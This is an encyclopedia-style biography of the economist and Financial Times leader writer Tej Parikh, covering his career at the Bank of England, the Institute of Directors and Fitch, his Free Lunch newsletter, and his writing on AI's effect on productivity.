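# Tej Parikh: career as an economist and Financial Times writer, and his work on AI

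## Education and career before the Financial Times, 2008 to 2022

Tej Parikh is a British economist and journalist. He writes economics editorials for the Financial Times (FT), as well as the Sunday edition of Free Lunch, its economic policy newsletter. Before he joined the FT in 2022, he was an economist at the Bank of England, a journalist in Phnom Penh, chief economist at the Institute of Directors (IoD) and a director of economics at Fitch Ratings, a credit rating agency. This outline comes from *Tej Parikh*, a guest biography on the website of the podcast Power Struggle.

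Most of the exact dates come from a weaker source, Stackforce's *Tej Parikh*, a career profile on a recruitment site that seems to have copied it from elsewhere. The site labels him a "CEO", a title that appears nowhere in the career it lists. His main jobs are better supported, but this profile is the only source for his degrees, his first government job and the names of his teams at the Bank.

### University, Whitehall and the Bank of England

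According to the profile, Parikh studied economics at University College London from 2008 to 2011. In the summer of 2010, he spent about two months as an analyst in the Government Economic Service, which supplies economists to government departments. He worked at the Department for Work and Pensions, in a unit that modelled the economy and the population.

He joined the Bank of England in October 2011 and spent most of the next two years on bank lending data. His team tracked how British commercial banks were funding themselves and how easily customers could get credit, while the banks were still dealing with the effects of the 2008 crisis. In September 2013 he moved to Financial Market Intelligence, a group on the Bank's markets side, where he helped coordinate and evaluate its analysis of threats to the global financial system.

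He left in June 2014 and moved from work on the balance sheets of British banks to a master's degree in development economics at Yale, which he finished in 2015. His next two jobs followed from this change of subject. In August 2015 he consulted briefly for the Institute for State Effectiveness on how to measure whether a state works. He then took a job in Cambodia.

### Phnom Penh and freelance journalism

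Parikh was an associate editor at The Cambodia Daily, an English-language newspaper, from August 2015 to April 2016. His author page on the newspaper's website, *Posts by Tej Parikh*, lists 46 articles. The oldest is *Despite Strong Growth, Economy Still Fragile*, a news analysis dated 8 October 2015.

The article opened with a recent International Monetary Fund forecast that Cambodia would grow by an average of 7.2 per cent a year until 2020, almost double the global rate. Parikh qualified this with other figures. Garments made up about 80 per cent of exports. The official poverty rate had fallen from 53 per cent in 2004 to 19 per cent in 2012, but the World Bank had warned that even a small shock could push most of those who had escaped poverty back into it. On the Fragile States Index, a yearly ranking by the Washington organisation Fund for Peace, Cambodia's score had slowly worsened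 while its output grew, and had barely moved since 2010.

The harsher judgements in the piece come from the people Parikh interviewed. Sophal Ear, an associate professor at Occidental College in Los Angeles, told him that economic growth "is only a number" and need not mean that poverty had fallen. Jayant Menon, an economist at the Asian Development Bank, said that other countries in the region had made themselves less vulnerable by moving workers from low-productivity jobs into high-productivity manufacturing. Napoleon Navarro of the UN Development Programme was more hopeful and thought that the right policies seemed to be in place. Parikh ended with Ear, who said that Cambodia was living off low-hanging fruit and would run out of it. Parikh's own influence shows mostly in the order of the piece, which gives the headline figure first and then the reasons not to rely on it.

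For the rest of that autumn he covered foreign aid, mobile money, Cambodia's poor performance on human development and the opportunities that the region's ageing population might create for Cambodian workers. The following March he and Khy Sovuthy co-wrote a story about the country's stalled democratic progress.

Parikh was back in London in 2016, working freelance. According to the Stackforce profile, he researched geopolitics for the consultancy Wikistrat from July of that year, contributing to its simulations and forecasts, and assessed political risk in Europe for a firm called Nova Europa until April 2017. The profile also lists many outlets that published him, including Foreign Affairs, Foreign Policy, The Guardian and Reuters. He continued to write freelance after taking a full-time job in July 2017.

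### The Institute of Directors

That job was at the IoD, a British membership body for company directors. It offers them training and contacts and lobbies the government on business policy. Most of its members run small or medium-sized firms, as Parikh told MPs when they questioned him alongside the Confederation of British Industry (CBI).

An economist at the IoD does some research and a good deal of advocacy. *Michael Martins*, the Lowy Institute's biography of an earlier IoD economist, describes working across macroeconomic subjects and developing new policy. Parikh also commented on official statistics for the press, passed on survey results to politicians and briefed IoD members. He discussed the pandemic and the coming March Budget on the IoD's podcast in *Covid-19 developments, the economy, and the forthcoming budget*, and longer-term influences on the recovery in *Long-term factors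 affecting the UK's economic recovery from the pandemic*.

Accounts of Parikh's title at the Institute of Directors (IoD) differ. Some list him as chief economist for the whole period from 2017 to 2021. The page for his farewell podcast, *Tej Perikh, Chief Economist, reflects on his four years at the IoD* (the misspelling is the institute's), also mentions a four-year stint "in the role". According to the Stackforce profile, however, he started as senior economist in July 2017 and became chief economist in May 2019.

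The second version is almost certainly right. Machinery Market, a trade publication, quoted him as "senior economist" in an article about second-quarter productivity figures. The article is undated, but it mentions the Chancellor's promises at the Conservative Party conference, so it was written in an autumn, probably in 2018. Whatever the year, he was then at the IoD without the title of chief economist, so he cannot have held it for his whole time there. The four years in the podcast's description make sense as his total time at the institute. The month of the promotion still depends on the profile.

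In his comments to Machinery Market, Parikh also gave his view of Britain's weak productivity growth, a problem he has kept returning to. Labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked or per worker, had risen by 0.5 per cent in the quarter. But Parikh said that Britain, with a near-record number of people in work, was struggling to get more out of each of them, and that weak wage growth was the result. He partly blamed uncertainty, which had held back investment. He also wanted the government to get back to domestic economic policy, and in particular to help smaller businesses grow and "invest in established technologies". On this view, Britain needed ordinary firms to use existing inventions more than it needed new ones.

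Much of the uncertainty of those years came from Brexit. In April 2019, a month before his promotion, Parikh published an article in Foreign Policy titled "Britain Can't Afford to Keep Talking About Brexit". The title is similar to his earlier complaint about productivity, that the domestic agenda had been delayed.

### Covid-19: the case for small companies

Early in the pandemic, the IoD surveyed 710 business leaders. City A.M.'s *UK firms say they are still under threat despite coronavirus support* reported that 39 per cent called the virus a "severe threat" to their firm, just over 30 per cent called it a "high threat", and only 5 per cent called it a low one. The institute asked the government to do more for firms without premises and for directors who own their companies.

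Parikh took these arguments to Parliament twice. On 14 May 2020, just after the Prime Minister set out how the first lockdown would end, he appeared before the Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) Committee. UK Parliament's *Committee examines impact of coronavirus on businesses and workers* (2020) lists him as chief economist, alongside witnesses from the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the consumer group Which?. On 6 October, with infections rising again, he gave evidence to the Treasury Committee. At both hearings he spoke for the membership, usually saying "we" and often citing survey figures, so the transcripts reflect the IoD's position more reliably than his private opinions.

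Both include the complaint that government support left out many people who own and run a small company, pay themselves a low salary and take the rest in dividends. The furlough scheme, under which the state paid 80 per cent of the wages of staff who were not working, ignored dividends, and the separate scheme for the self-employed excluded these directors. The Treasury could not easily distinguish dividends from a person's own company from ordinary investment income, which it did not want to replace. In the BEIS Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Parikh answered that directors have a paper trail of what they have paid themselves, so officials could check claims by hand. He accepted that this would be slow and suggested grants as a fallback. Paul Nowak of the TUC, the trade union federation, agreed that the group needed help, since film crews and others often have to work through their own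 companies. But he did not think the solution was straightforward, and warned against leaving a scheme open to abuse.

That July the committee's chair wrote to the Business Secretary about gaps in support. The letter, BEIS Committee (2020), included directors paid in dividends among those who had missed out, and cited an estimate that the gaps could have affected over a million people. Several witnesses, including Parikh, had raised the issue. By the autumn the campaign had made no progress with the Treasury. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Parikh still called owner-directors probably the biggest gap, and said the IoD had "not really had much back" when it raised this. He was otherwise broadly content with the Treasury, which held weekly calls with the IoD.

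Parikh wanted flexibility on furlough in May and feared a "cliff edge" by October. The early rules kept a worker on furlough for at least three weeks at a time. He told the BEIS Committee that a firm might need to bring someone back quickly to cover for a sick colleague. He also asked the government not to raise employers' share of the cost before their revenue had recovered.

By October employers were paying 20 per cent, and the job support scheme, due to replace furlough in November, would raise their contribution to 55 per cent of normal pay for an employee working a third of normal hours. Parikh told the Treasury Committee that this pushed firms towards keeping one worker instead of two part-timers. On cost he was right, because two employees each working a third of their hours would cost a firm 110 per cent of one salary for two-thirds of one person's work, whereas one full-time employee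 would cost 100 per cent and do all of it. A firm would need another reason to keep both, such as loyalty or the cost of hiring again later, and Parikh accepted that many employers had such reasons. The government also offered a bonus for retaining staff, but 80 per cent of IoD members said it had no real effect on their incentives.

### Debt, technology and automation

Parikh also worried about what would happen when the emergency loans fell due, and in May he described them as a future drag on growth. By the autumn, around half of the IoD's members expected their debts to hurt their recovery and investment over the next 18 months, and he thought that about a third of borrowers could have serious trouble repaying. He proposed that small firms repay only once they made a profit, much as graduates repay student loans. Over half of the members supported some restructuring of this kind, though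 the survey was of likely borrowers, who would benefit from easier repayments.

Parikh told the BEIS Committee that one in three members wanted an incentive to invest, whether in adapting their workplaces or in "technology and automation". In October he said that some businesses had fitted three years' worth of technology investment into three months, but many small and medium-sized ones had not. He asked the Treasury Committee for a wider research and development tax credit that would cover the digital tools firms need for remote work or online trade.

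Rain Newton-Smith, the CBI's chief economist, backed the tax credit but was more positive about digital investment. In a survey by the CBI and the London School of Economics, more than 60 per cent of businesses had increased their investment in digital technology during the crisis. The two claims can both be true, since a firm that buys some video-conferencing licences has increased its investment, but not by three years' worth. Parikh had also told Machinery Market that smaller firms were slow to take up technology that others already used. Automation came up only as one thing they might buy, and he did not mention artificial intelligence at either hearing.

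He was more cautious about broader economic policy. He told the Treasury Committee that negative interest rates might encourage lending in theory but would do little if firms did not want to borrow, and that the Bank of England should take its time. IoD members did not instinctively favour spending their way out of trouble, but with borrowing costs near record lows, Parikh thought the government could afford to spend more and tax less. He thought raising taxes too soon might choke off the recovery, and preferred to bring the debt down through growth.

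Employers already received some tax relief for training their staff. Parikh suggested to the BEIS Committee that people on furlough or out of work should also get tax relief, so that they could retrain quickly.

### Fitch Ratings

Parikh left the IoD in July 2021, and Kitty Ussher, a former Labour MP, succeeded him that September. He became a director in the economics team at Fitch Ratings, which grades how likely governments and companies are to repay their debts. The Stackforce profile describes his work there as global macroeconomic strategy and forecasting, focused on Europe. Within weeks he was on CNBC, saying that the data pointed to "significant" price pressure. He stayed at Fitch for about a year and moved to the FT in August 2022.

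## The Financial Times: editorials and the Sunday newsletter, from 2022

Parikh became the FT's economics leader writer. A leader is an unsigned newspaper editorial, so this is the same job that the Power Struggle biography calls "economics editorial writer". According to Stackforce, he still held the post around June 2026, three years and ten months after he joined the paper. In October 2026, at least one reference page still listed him as working at Fitch.

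At the FT, "commentator" is a separate post from leader writer. Martin Sandbu, the economist who started the Free Lunch newsletter, has held both. He began as the paper's economics leader writer and later became its European economics commentator, according to Abbey's page for his book *The Economics of Belonging*. The FT also uses the word loosely, describing the interviewers in one of its series, including Parikh, as "top FT commentators", although commentator is not Parikh's title.

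### Leaders, signed articles and Free Lunch

The FT's leaders are unsigned because they give the newspaper's opinion. Parikh presumably drafted many of the economics leaders after August 2022, but readers cannot tell which ones. Even a leader he wrote entirely himself would state the FT's position, so it would not be good evidence of his own. The same caution applies to his testimony for the IoD, although the transcript names him.

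In his signed columns, Parikh makes his own arguments. In July 2025, for example, he wrote that Donald Trump's stream of announcements overloads investors with information.

In *Adam Posen*, part of the FT's Economists Exchange series, Parikh interviewed the president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. They discussed the return of industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) during Biden's presidency, probably in 2023. Posen attacked Biden's green subsidies because they rose with production, came with trade barriers and invited other countries to retaliate. It would be wrong to attribute these opinions to Parikh.

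As well as asking questions, Parikh volunteered that trying to copy entire supply chains was "enormously inefficient", and that for green technology or chips it would cost trillions. He agreed that countries could specialise in what they do well and import the rest. He also raised opposing points, such as the heavy investment in postwar West Germany, Japan and South Korea, but attributed them to "some". His own remarks broadly favoured free trade, with a role for the state in emergencies such as the pandemic and the cost of living crisis, when he thought government support had been justified.

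Most of Parikh's signed work on economic policy is in the newsletter Free Lunch, which started in February 2015 as a weekday email under Sandbu's name. Roush (2015) wrote in *FT starts daily economics newsletter* that each issue would contain Sandbu's analysis of one policy topic and some recommended reading. Free Lunch now goes to premium subscribers on Thursdays and Sundays. Parikh writes the Sunday edition, and Sandbu apparently writes the Thursday one. It is not clear when Parikh took over Sundays, but he had done so by 18 May 2025, when he promoted that day's edition on Bluesky as his own newsletter (Parikh, 2025).

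He announced 17 Sunday editions on his feed between then and 9 November 2025. Nine are mainly about the United States, three about Britain, two about China and two about rich economies in general. The last is an interview about AI. Most of the editions on the United States are critical of Trump's policies or doubtful about the strength of the economy, though on 2 November he took up a reader's challenge to find the economic upsides of Trump's second term.

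Copies of the newsletter outside the FT can omit the byline. One edition from early 2026, Financial Times (2026), is about the costs of having fewer recessions, and a blog's copy of it names only the editor, Harvey Nriapia. The text includes the phrase "I noted in the June 15 edition", and Parikh had announced that edition as his, so he almost certainly wrote this one too. The same blog post continues directly into a separate FT news story about AI and the Federal Reserve, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for part of the newsletter.

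The recessions edition is typical of the Sunday newsletter. Parikh opens with a fact that sounds reassuring, asks whether it is, and tests the answer with long runs of data and comments from economists. His article on Cambodia's growth, written ten years earlier, had a similar order. He still quotes economists in the newsletter, but he chooses the question and draws the conclusion himself.

### Britain's productivity

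British productivity growth slowed sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. Economists call this the "productivity puzzle" because no single cause seems to explain it. On 1 June 2025 Parikh rejected the term and said that Britain's problem was policymaking. This criticism went further than his complaint at the IoD about a neglected domestic agenda.

He followed this with two editions on the Labour government. On 29 June he judged that, after a year in power, it was failing in its mission to raise growth. On 13 July he discussed how it could quickly repair the public finances without further damaging growth. The summary under the headline called for "painful spending cuts and broad-based tax rises".

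This is very different from his view in 2020 that the government could afford to spend more and tax less. But borrowing had since become more expensive, and he was then speaking for company directors, who had an obvious interest in lower taxes.

Productivity has picked up since he wrote. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, found little sign that this was just because low-paid work was disappearing, which would raise the average without making anyone more productive. Hospitality, a low-paid sector that has faced higher employment costs, accounted for 6.6 per cent of employees in the second quarter of 2026, no lower than in the late 2010s. Across around 400 occupations, jobs paying less than the median grew faster in the year to April 2025 than jobs paying more. Almost all of the improvement came from faster productivity growth within sectors.

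These findings rule out one explanation but don't provide another, which slightly weakens the claim that there is no puzzle. If policy was the problem, a change in policy should explain the recovery, and it is not obvious which change does.

### Creative destruction and regulation

In "creative destruction", new firms and technologies drive out old ones. This hurts the losers, but it moves workers and capital to where they produce more. In the edition of 15 June 2025, Parikh wrote about what he called the "rising resistance" to it in advanced economies. The early 2026 edition sums up the evidence that, over the past few decades, firms have opened and closed less often and fewer jobs have moved between them.

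Four months after the June edition, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the Nobel Prize in economics, in large part for their theory of growth through creative destruction. In a review of the laureates' work, the economist Balázs Égert used the theory to interpret the productivity slowdown in rich countries since the mid-2000s, and listed weaker creative destruction among the causes. Parikh's claim is therefore well within mainstream economics, though it is harder to establish why creative destruction has weakened.

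According to the Financial Times edition on recessions, the American economy spent about a tenth of the past five decades in recession (58 months), down from about a quarter of the five decades before (143 months). Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank counted four American recessions since 1982 and nine in the previous 40 years. According to the edition, this is partly because the economy moved from farming, which depends on the weather, to manufacturing and then services. Global supply chains also held prices down, so central banks had less need to raise interest rates, and governments became more willing to spend in a slump.

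To provide this help, governments have run up debts in peacetime on a scale once seen only in wars. Deborah Lucas, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that they may be unable to borrow cheaply when the next large shock arrives. Investors who expect a rescue also take more risks. In a 2024 paper cited in the edition, John Cochrane and Amit Seru of the Hoover Institution argue that the expectation of central bank support pushes up share prices and encourages borrowing.

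The last harm is to productivity. Ufuk Akcigit, an economist at the University of Chicago, said that recessions can be "cleansing", because weak firms close and their workers and capital go elsewhere. For this to work well, promising firms must still be able to borrow, bankruptcies must be quick, and policy must help people retrain and find new jobs instead of preserving particular companies. Long expansions and easy credit help keep weak firms alive.

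Akcigit also noted that some downturns, including the 2008 financial crisis, can get in the way of this process. The 2008 crisis is a large exception, since it brought the worst recession for decades and British productivity growth slowed afterwards. Parikh allows for other causes too, such as established firms protecting their position. He concludes: "Downturns are painful. Avoiding them comes at a cost, too." He does not recommend recessions, however, and suggests that fiscal discipline, market corrections and careful supply-side policy could have the same effect.

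This is in tension with Parikh's proposal at the IoD to tie the repayment of emergency loans to profits, since loans on those terms can prop up weak companies. A reasonable defence is that a lockdown shuts good and bad firms alike, so closures during one are a poor guide to which firms deserve to survive, but this defence weakens the longer the support lasts.

Regulation is another possible cause. A large, established company can spread the cost of complying with a rule over more sales than a newcomer can, so more rules may mean fewer challengers. On 14 September 2025, Parikh claimed that advanced economies were "getting submerged" under more and more red tape.

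The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, broadly supports him on the facts. According to its *Regulating in a fast changing and complex world*, the stock of regulation has expanded steadily, and there is evidence linking this to weaker productivity growth and less economic dynamism. But the OECD also attributes the expansion partly to new technology, environmental worries and the public's wish for protection, so the amount of regulation is a poor guide to how much of it is useless. It asks governments for better rules, not simply fewer.

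### China's innovation paradox

On 19 October 2025, Parikh wrote about what he called "China's innovation paradox". He argued that industrial policy had turned the country into a technological power but had not led to productivity growth.

The following month, a development blogger used his charts as the starting point for a longer case against the Chinese model in gulzar05 (2025), *Hard limits to China's growth model*. The post does not separate Parikh's figures from the blogger's additions. The technological half of the paradox is based on a count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which put China ahead in 57 of 64 critical technologies in 2019–23, up from 3 in 2003–07. The institute ranks countries by highly cited research papers, so the count measures strength in research more than success in turning research into products.

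The other half concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. China's has slowed considerably. Economists at the International Monetary Fund put the country's industrial subsidies at 4.4 per cent of GDP in 2023, and estimated that they may have lowered TFP by 1.2 per cent and GDP by 2 per cent. The money has tended to go to well-connected firms and has made it harder for others to enter the market. In 2024 more than a quarter of listed companies outside finance did not earn enough to cover their interest payments, up from about a tenth in 2018. The editions on creative destruction describe the same problem of weak firms holding on to workers and capital, but in China the state deliberately put much of the capital there.

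Research on Made in China 2025, Beijing's main plan for upgrading manufacturing, supports the part about productivity. According to a summary from SCCEI, Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy, the plan increased subsidies and research and development spending at the firms it covered, but the researchers found few clear gains in labour productivity or total factor productivity.

They also found few clear gains in Chinese, American or European patents, which counts against the other half of Parikh's claim. The firms would apparently have done about as well without the plan. China's technological rise is real, but on this evidence industrial policy may deserve less credit for it than Parikh gave.

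Zongshuai Fan, a researcher at Cambridge, also thinks that people give subsidies too much credit, though for a different reason. The FT published a short version of Fan (2026), *Beyond subsidies*, as a letter. Fan does not mention Parikh and may not be replying to him. Fan points to China's many engineers and its dense networks of suppliers. More than 5.2 million people earned bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics there between 2020 and 2022, and the robot maker Unitree gets only about a fifth of its components from abroad. This helps to explain how China builds things so well, but not why productivity growth has slowed.

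Parikh seems to have moved closer to Fan's view in a later article, though the evidence for what he wrote is thin. Summarised Essays' *China's Comparative Advantage Is Industrial Policy* (2026) is an apparently machine-written summary of an FT piece that the site credits to him. In this account, Western governments spent more than $1 trillion in 2025 trying to counter Chinese industrial policy, and may have learned the wrong lesson from it. China's real advantage is that it can get state banks, local governments and manufacturers to follow one strategy, and in electric cars and renewable energy it had no established industry to hold it back. According to the summary, he advised Europe to concentrate on frontier innovation, where its research base gives it an advantage, rather than try to outspend China. In their interview, Posen had similarly argued that Britain should stay out of a subsidy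 war over manufacturing and build on its strengths in business services, universities and culture.

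## How AI became a subject of his writing, 2024 to 2026

Parikh came to AI through a complaint he had made at the IoD, that ordinary firms were slow to adopt existing technology. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, raised the same worry on a larger scale. His earliest known signed piece on it is an interview from January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. He may have drafted unsigned editorials on AI before then.

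### The first interview with Erik Brynjolfsson

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has studied the effect of computers on productivity since the early 1990s, made the optimistic case in the interview. He regards AI as a general purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads across most sectors, improves quickly and prompts further inventions. Such a technology can raise productivity for decades. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of technology with the light bulb, which raised output per hour as it spread but stopped adding to growth once everyone had one.

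Brynjolfsson's best evidence was a study of customer service he had written with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A company gave its staff an AI tool that suggested replies during conversations with customers. Staff with the tool resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced resolved 34 per cent more. The most skilled gained little, probably because the tool was trained on conversations like theirs and passed on their habits. The study is good evidence about one job that suits a text tool unusually well, but it can't show how many other jobs would benefit as much.

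He expected American productivity to grow by about 3 per cent a year, compared with an official forecast of 1.4 per cent. Over ten years, workers would become about 34 per cent more productive at his rate and about 15 per cent more productive at the official one. That difference would matter a great deal because, according to Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, productivity growth limits how fast material living standards can rise.

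By early 2024 no such boom had appeared. Brynjolfsson explained its absence with the productivity J-curve, an idea he had developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock. For example, a firm with 20 employees might have sales of £2 million a year, or £100,000 per employee. It buys an AI system, and two employees spend the first year reorganising the firm's records and retraining their colleagues instead of serving customers. Sales would fall to £1.8 million, and measured productivity would fall by 10 per cent to £90,000 per employee.

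But those two employees have produced a better way of working that the firm will use for years. Because the firm doesn't sell it, official output figures mostly leave it out. By the third year, all 20 employees are serving customers again, and each handles 15 per cent more work than before. Sales reach £2.3 million, or £115,000 per employee. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs well above its starting point, roughly in a J shape.

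A bad investment also begins with a dip in productivity. If the new system never worked, the firm's first-year figures would look the same, so weak productivity in the early years is poor evidence for or against AI.

Parikh asked about this weak point, raising the lagging investment by the firms that were supposed to adopt AI. Without that investment, the second half of the J never arrives. He also asked about job disruption, the danger of monopoly and the idea of an international compact on AI modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments jointly fund.

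His question about CERN is the closest his known signed work comes to AI safety or regulation. He asked it as an interviewer, so it shows that he thought the idea worth discussing, but not that he supported it. FT editorials have taken positions on the ethics of AI and on sharing its gains, but these are the newspaper's views.

Brynjolfsson also warned of a "Turing trap", his term for the harm done by building AI to imitate and replace people instead of extending what they can do. Parikh returned to the idea in 2025.

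### The bear case for AI

In July 2024 Parikh published a much gloomier article, "The bear case for AI" (a bear is someone who expects prices to fall). *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*, a post in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective by Erik Hoel, an American neuroscientist whom Parikh had quoted, includes part of his argument.

Hoel contributed what he called the "supply paradox of AI". Models learn best where training data is abundant, but more of what people already produce in abundance, such as online commentary, is not worth much. On this view, AI becomes good at the things that are least valuable.

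Parikh cited a US Census Bureau survey in which businesses reported using generative AI for writing, images and video, automated marketing and processing information. He considered these uses "not particularly high value." He thought sophisticated models could do deeper scientific work with specialist data, but that such data could be scarce or restricted.

Computer code is a major counterexample to the argument, because programmers have published enormous amounts of it and are still well paid. A task can also be cheap each time someone does it and still cost the economy a lot in total, as processing information surely does. Developers now train models partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes the models less dependent on human data. Hoel noted in July 2024 that high-functioning AI agents did not exist yet. They do now, so the survey's list of uses is a poor guide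 to how AI is used today.

Others were also sceptical about AI's economic effect in the month Parikh wrote. The Intrinsic Perspective also quotes The Economist, which had found that American output per hour was still below its pre-2020 trend. Goldman Sachs had built an index of firms that stood to gain most from adopting AI, and their shares had not beaten the wider market since the end of 2022. These findings were fair evidence that AI had not yet had much effect, though believers in the J-curve would have expected the same.

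### Acemoglu's calculation

The article also drew on Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who won the Nobel Prize that October. Parikh cited Acemoglu's forecasts of generative AI's effect on GDP, according to a university notice, MIT's *Financial Times Opinion* (2024). The forecasts come from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. In its central calculation, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

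Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about a fifth of the work in the American economy. Because automating a task can cost more than it saves, he used another study to estimate that automation would be worthwhile within ten years for only 23 per cent of that work, or 4.6 per cent of the economy.

For the cost saving he averaged two experiments. One was a study of professional writing, with a saving of 40 per cent, and the other was Brynjolfsson's own study of customer service, with 14 per cent. The average is 27 per cent, but this applies only to labour, which makes up about 57 per cent of the cost of the tasks. The overall saving is therefore about 15.4 per cent, and the calculation becomes:

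4.6% × 15.4% ≈ 0.7%

That gain is for a whole decade, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives it as 0.71 per cent. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear measures of success, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. His lower estimate is about 0.05 per cent a year. Greenspun (2025), quoting MIT Technology Review, reports this figure alongside a gain in GDP of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in new equipment.

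So the optimist and the sceptic relied partly on the same experiment. What divides them is how much of the economy AI will reach. Brynjolfsson's forecast implies that after ten years American workers would be about 17 per cent more productive than on the official forecast. If firms found it worthwhile to use AI for the entire fifth of the economy in Acemoglu's first estimate, his formula would still give a gain of only about 3 per cent. (Brynjolfsson was forecasting output per hour and Acemoglu TFP, but the difference between the two measures is far too small to explain this.)

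To reach 17 per cent, AI would have to affect far more work or do something the formula leaves out. The most important omission is research. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI has features of both a general purpose technology and an invention that, like the microscope, makes other inventions easier. If so, the savings on today's tasks are only part of the gain.

The 23 per cent figure is also shaky because it comes from research on computer vision. A firm may need to build a vision system for one particular job, while a language model can do many jobs for the price of a subscription. The estimate that AI could affect a fifth of work dates from 2023, and models have become far more capable since. I would treat Acemoglu's number as a reasonable estimate for the AI of 2023, not as a limit on what later systems can do.

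### Share prices, growth and a second interview

During 2025 Parikh wrote mostly about the American economy, where technology companies were spending heavily on AI. In his newsletter of 10 August, he argued that the rise of the "intangible economy" helped explain why American shares were doing so well. Intangible assets include software, data, brands and the skills of a trained workforce. Companies record much of their spending on these as a running cost, so they can look expensive relative to the assets on their books.

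Parikh's announcement of that edition doesn't mention AI, but one of the experts he consulted was Andrew McAfee, who has often written with Brynjolfsson. The better way of working in the J-curve example is also an intangible asset, so the argument could justify high prices for companies investing in AI. It could also justify almost any price, since outsiders can't easily check what an intangible asset is worth.

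On 7 September Parikh wrote that a few "narrow growth engines" were propping up an otherwise slowing American economy, under a headline about whether the country was already in recession. A reader who recommended the piece summarised it as saying that the economy was stagnating apart from healthcare and tech, and that wealthy people with stock market gains were driving consumption. The reader wrote "tech", not "AI".

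Insofar as AI was one of these engines, it worked through spending rather than productivity. A new data centre adds to GDP while a company is building it, whether or not anyone does useful work with it afterwards. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, notes that in the third quarter of 2025 capital spending at the biggest American technology companies overtook their operating earnings for the first time. For the moment, AI was using up resources faster than it was producing returns. So someone could accept that AI was holding up American growth in 2025 and still believe the bear case.

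The 9 November 2025 edition was a second interview with Brynjolfsson, headlined "Did we even need generative AI?". It is Parikh's latest known signed piece mainly about AI. In his announcement, he asked whether imitating humans was the right goal for technology, the question behind the Turing trap.

The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson objected to this goal in a 2022 essay. He argued that a machine that does a worker's job competes with that worker, so wages fall and income goes to whoever owns the machine. But people's work becomes more valuable when a machine does things they can't, because someone still has to work with it. Brynjolfsson calls replacing workers a trap because people who lose economic power tend to lose political power too, and then have no means of changing course.

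He also thinks imitation is unambitious. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job, they would have had more leisure and cheaper pots, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing new things.

In practice, it is hard to separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. The customer service tool helps staff, especially beginners, but if they resolve 14 per cent more problems an hour and the number of customers stays the same, the company needs about 12 per cent fewer hours of work. Whether the company cuts jobs depends at least as much on demand for its service as on the tool's design.

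The FT's summary of the interview attributes the doubt about mimicking humans to Brynjolfsson, so the headline shouldn't be read as Parikh's conclusion. But the subject is less hopeful than the forecast of a productivity boom in their first conversation, and it is close to Parikh's complaint in 2024 that people were using AI for things of little value.

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu hold similar views on this point. Acemoglu said that gains would remain elusive unless the industry prioritised reliable information for different kinds of workers over human-like conversation, according to MIT News's summary of a separate FT article by Robin Wigglesworth. Brynjolfsson argued in a McKinsey podcast, *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, that redesigning work offered more than replacing workers.

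### The two forecasts in 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the FT that the take-off had come, this time in his own opinion article rather than an interview with Parikh. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the main passage. Official statisticians had just lowered their count of American job growth in 2025 by about 403,000, while output had stayed strong. This meant fewer workers had produced that output than previously thought, so productivity was higher. Brynjolfsson put the increase for 2025 at roughly 2.7 per cent. The extract in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* gives the average for the past decade as 1.4 per cent.

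This is close to the 3 per cent he had given Parikh two years earlier. The revision to the jobs figures does not explain most of it, either. The United States has around 159 million payroll jobs, so a revision of 403,000 would change productivity by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

It is much less clear that AI was responsible. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck points out that output was growing at much the same pace as before, while firms had added far fewer hours of work. New technology could have this effect, but capital growth also slowed, which is odd if firms were investing heavily in tools to make their workers more productive. Luck calculates that the slowdown in labour growth can account for the whole pickup in TFP, leaving a slightly negative contribution from technology.

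Luck mentions that optimists could respond by arguing that the statistics badly undercount intangible capital, which is the J-curve argument again. This may be right, but it makes Brynjolfsson's case depend on assets that the official figures miss, just when he says the gains have become visible in those figures.

Another possible explanation is that firms had hardly any additional workers to hire, so they may have got more out of the ones they had, with or without AI. Barr (2026), a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over 2025. Parikh had argued in June 2025 that Trump's immigration policies would harm the economy more than his tariffs, and fewer immigrants would mean slower growth in the workforce.

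Other economists saw no take-off. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was missing from the data on employment, productivity and inflation, and from the profit margins of large companies outside the seven technology giants. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying "maybe not" about whether AI would eventually show up in the data, following a J-curve. In May, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) compared the situation with the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

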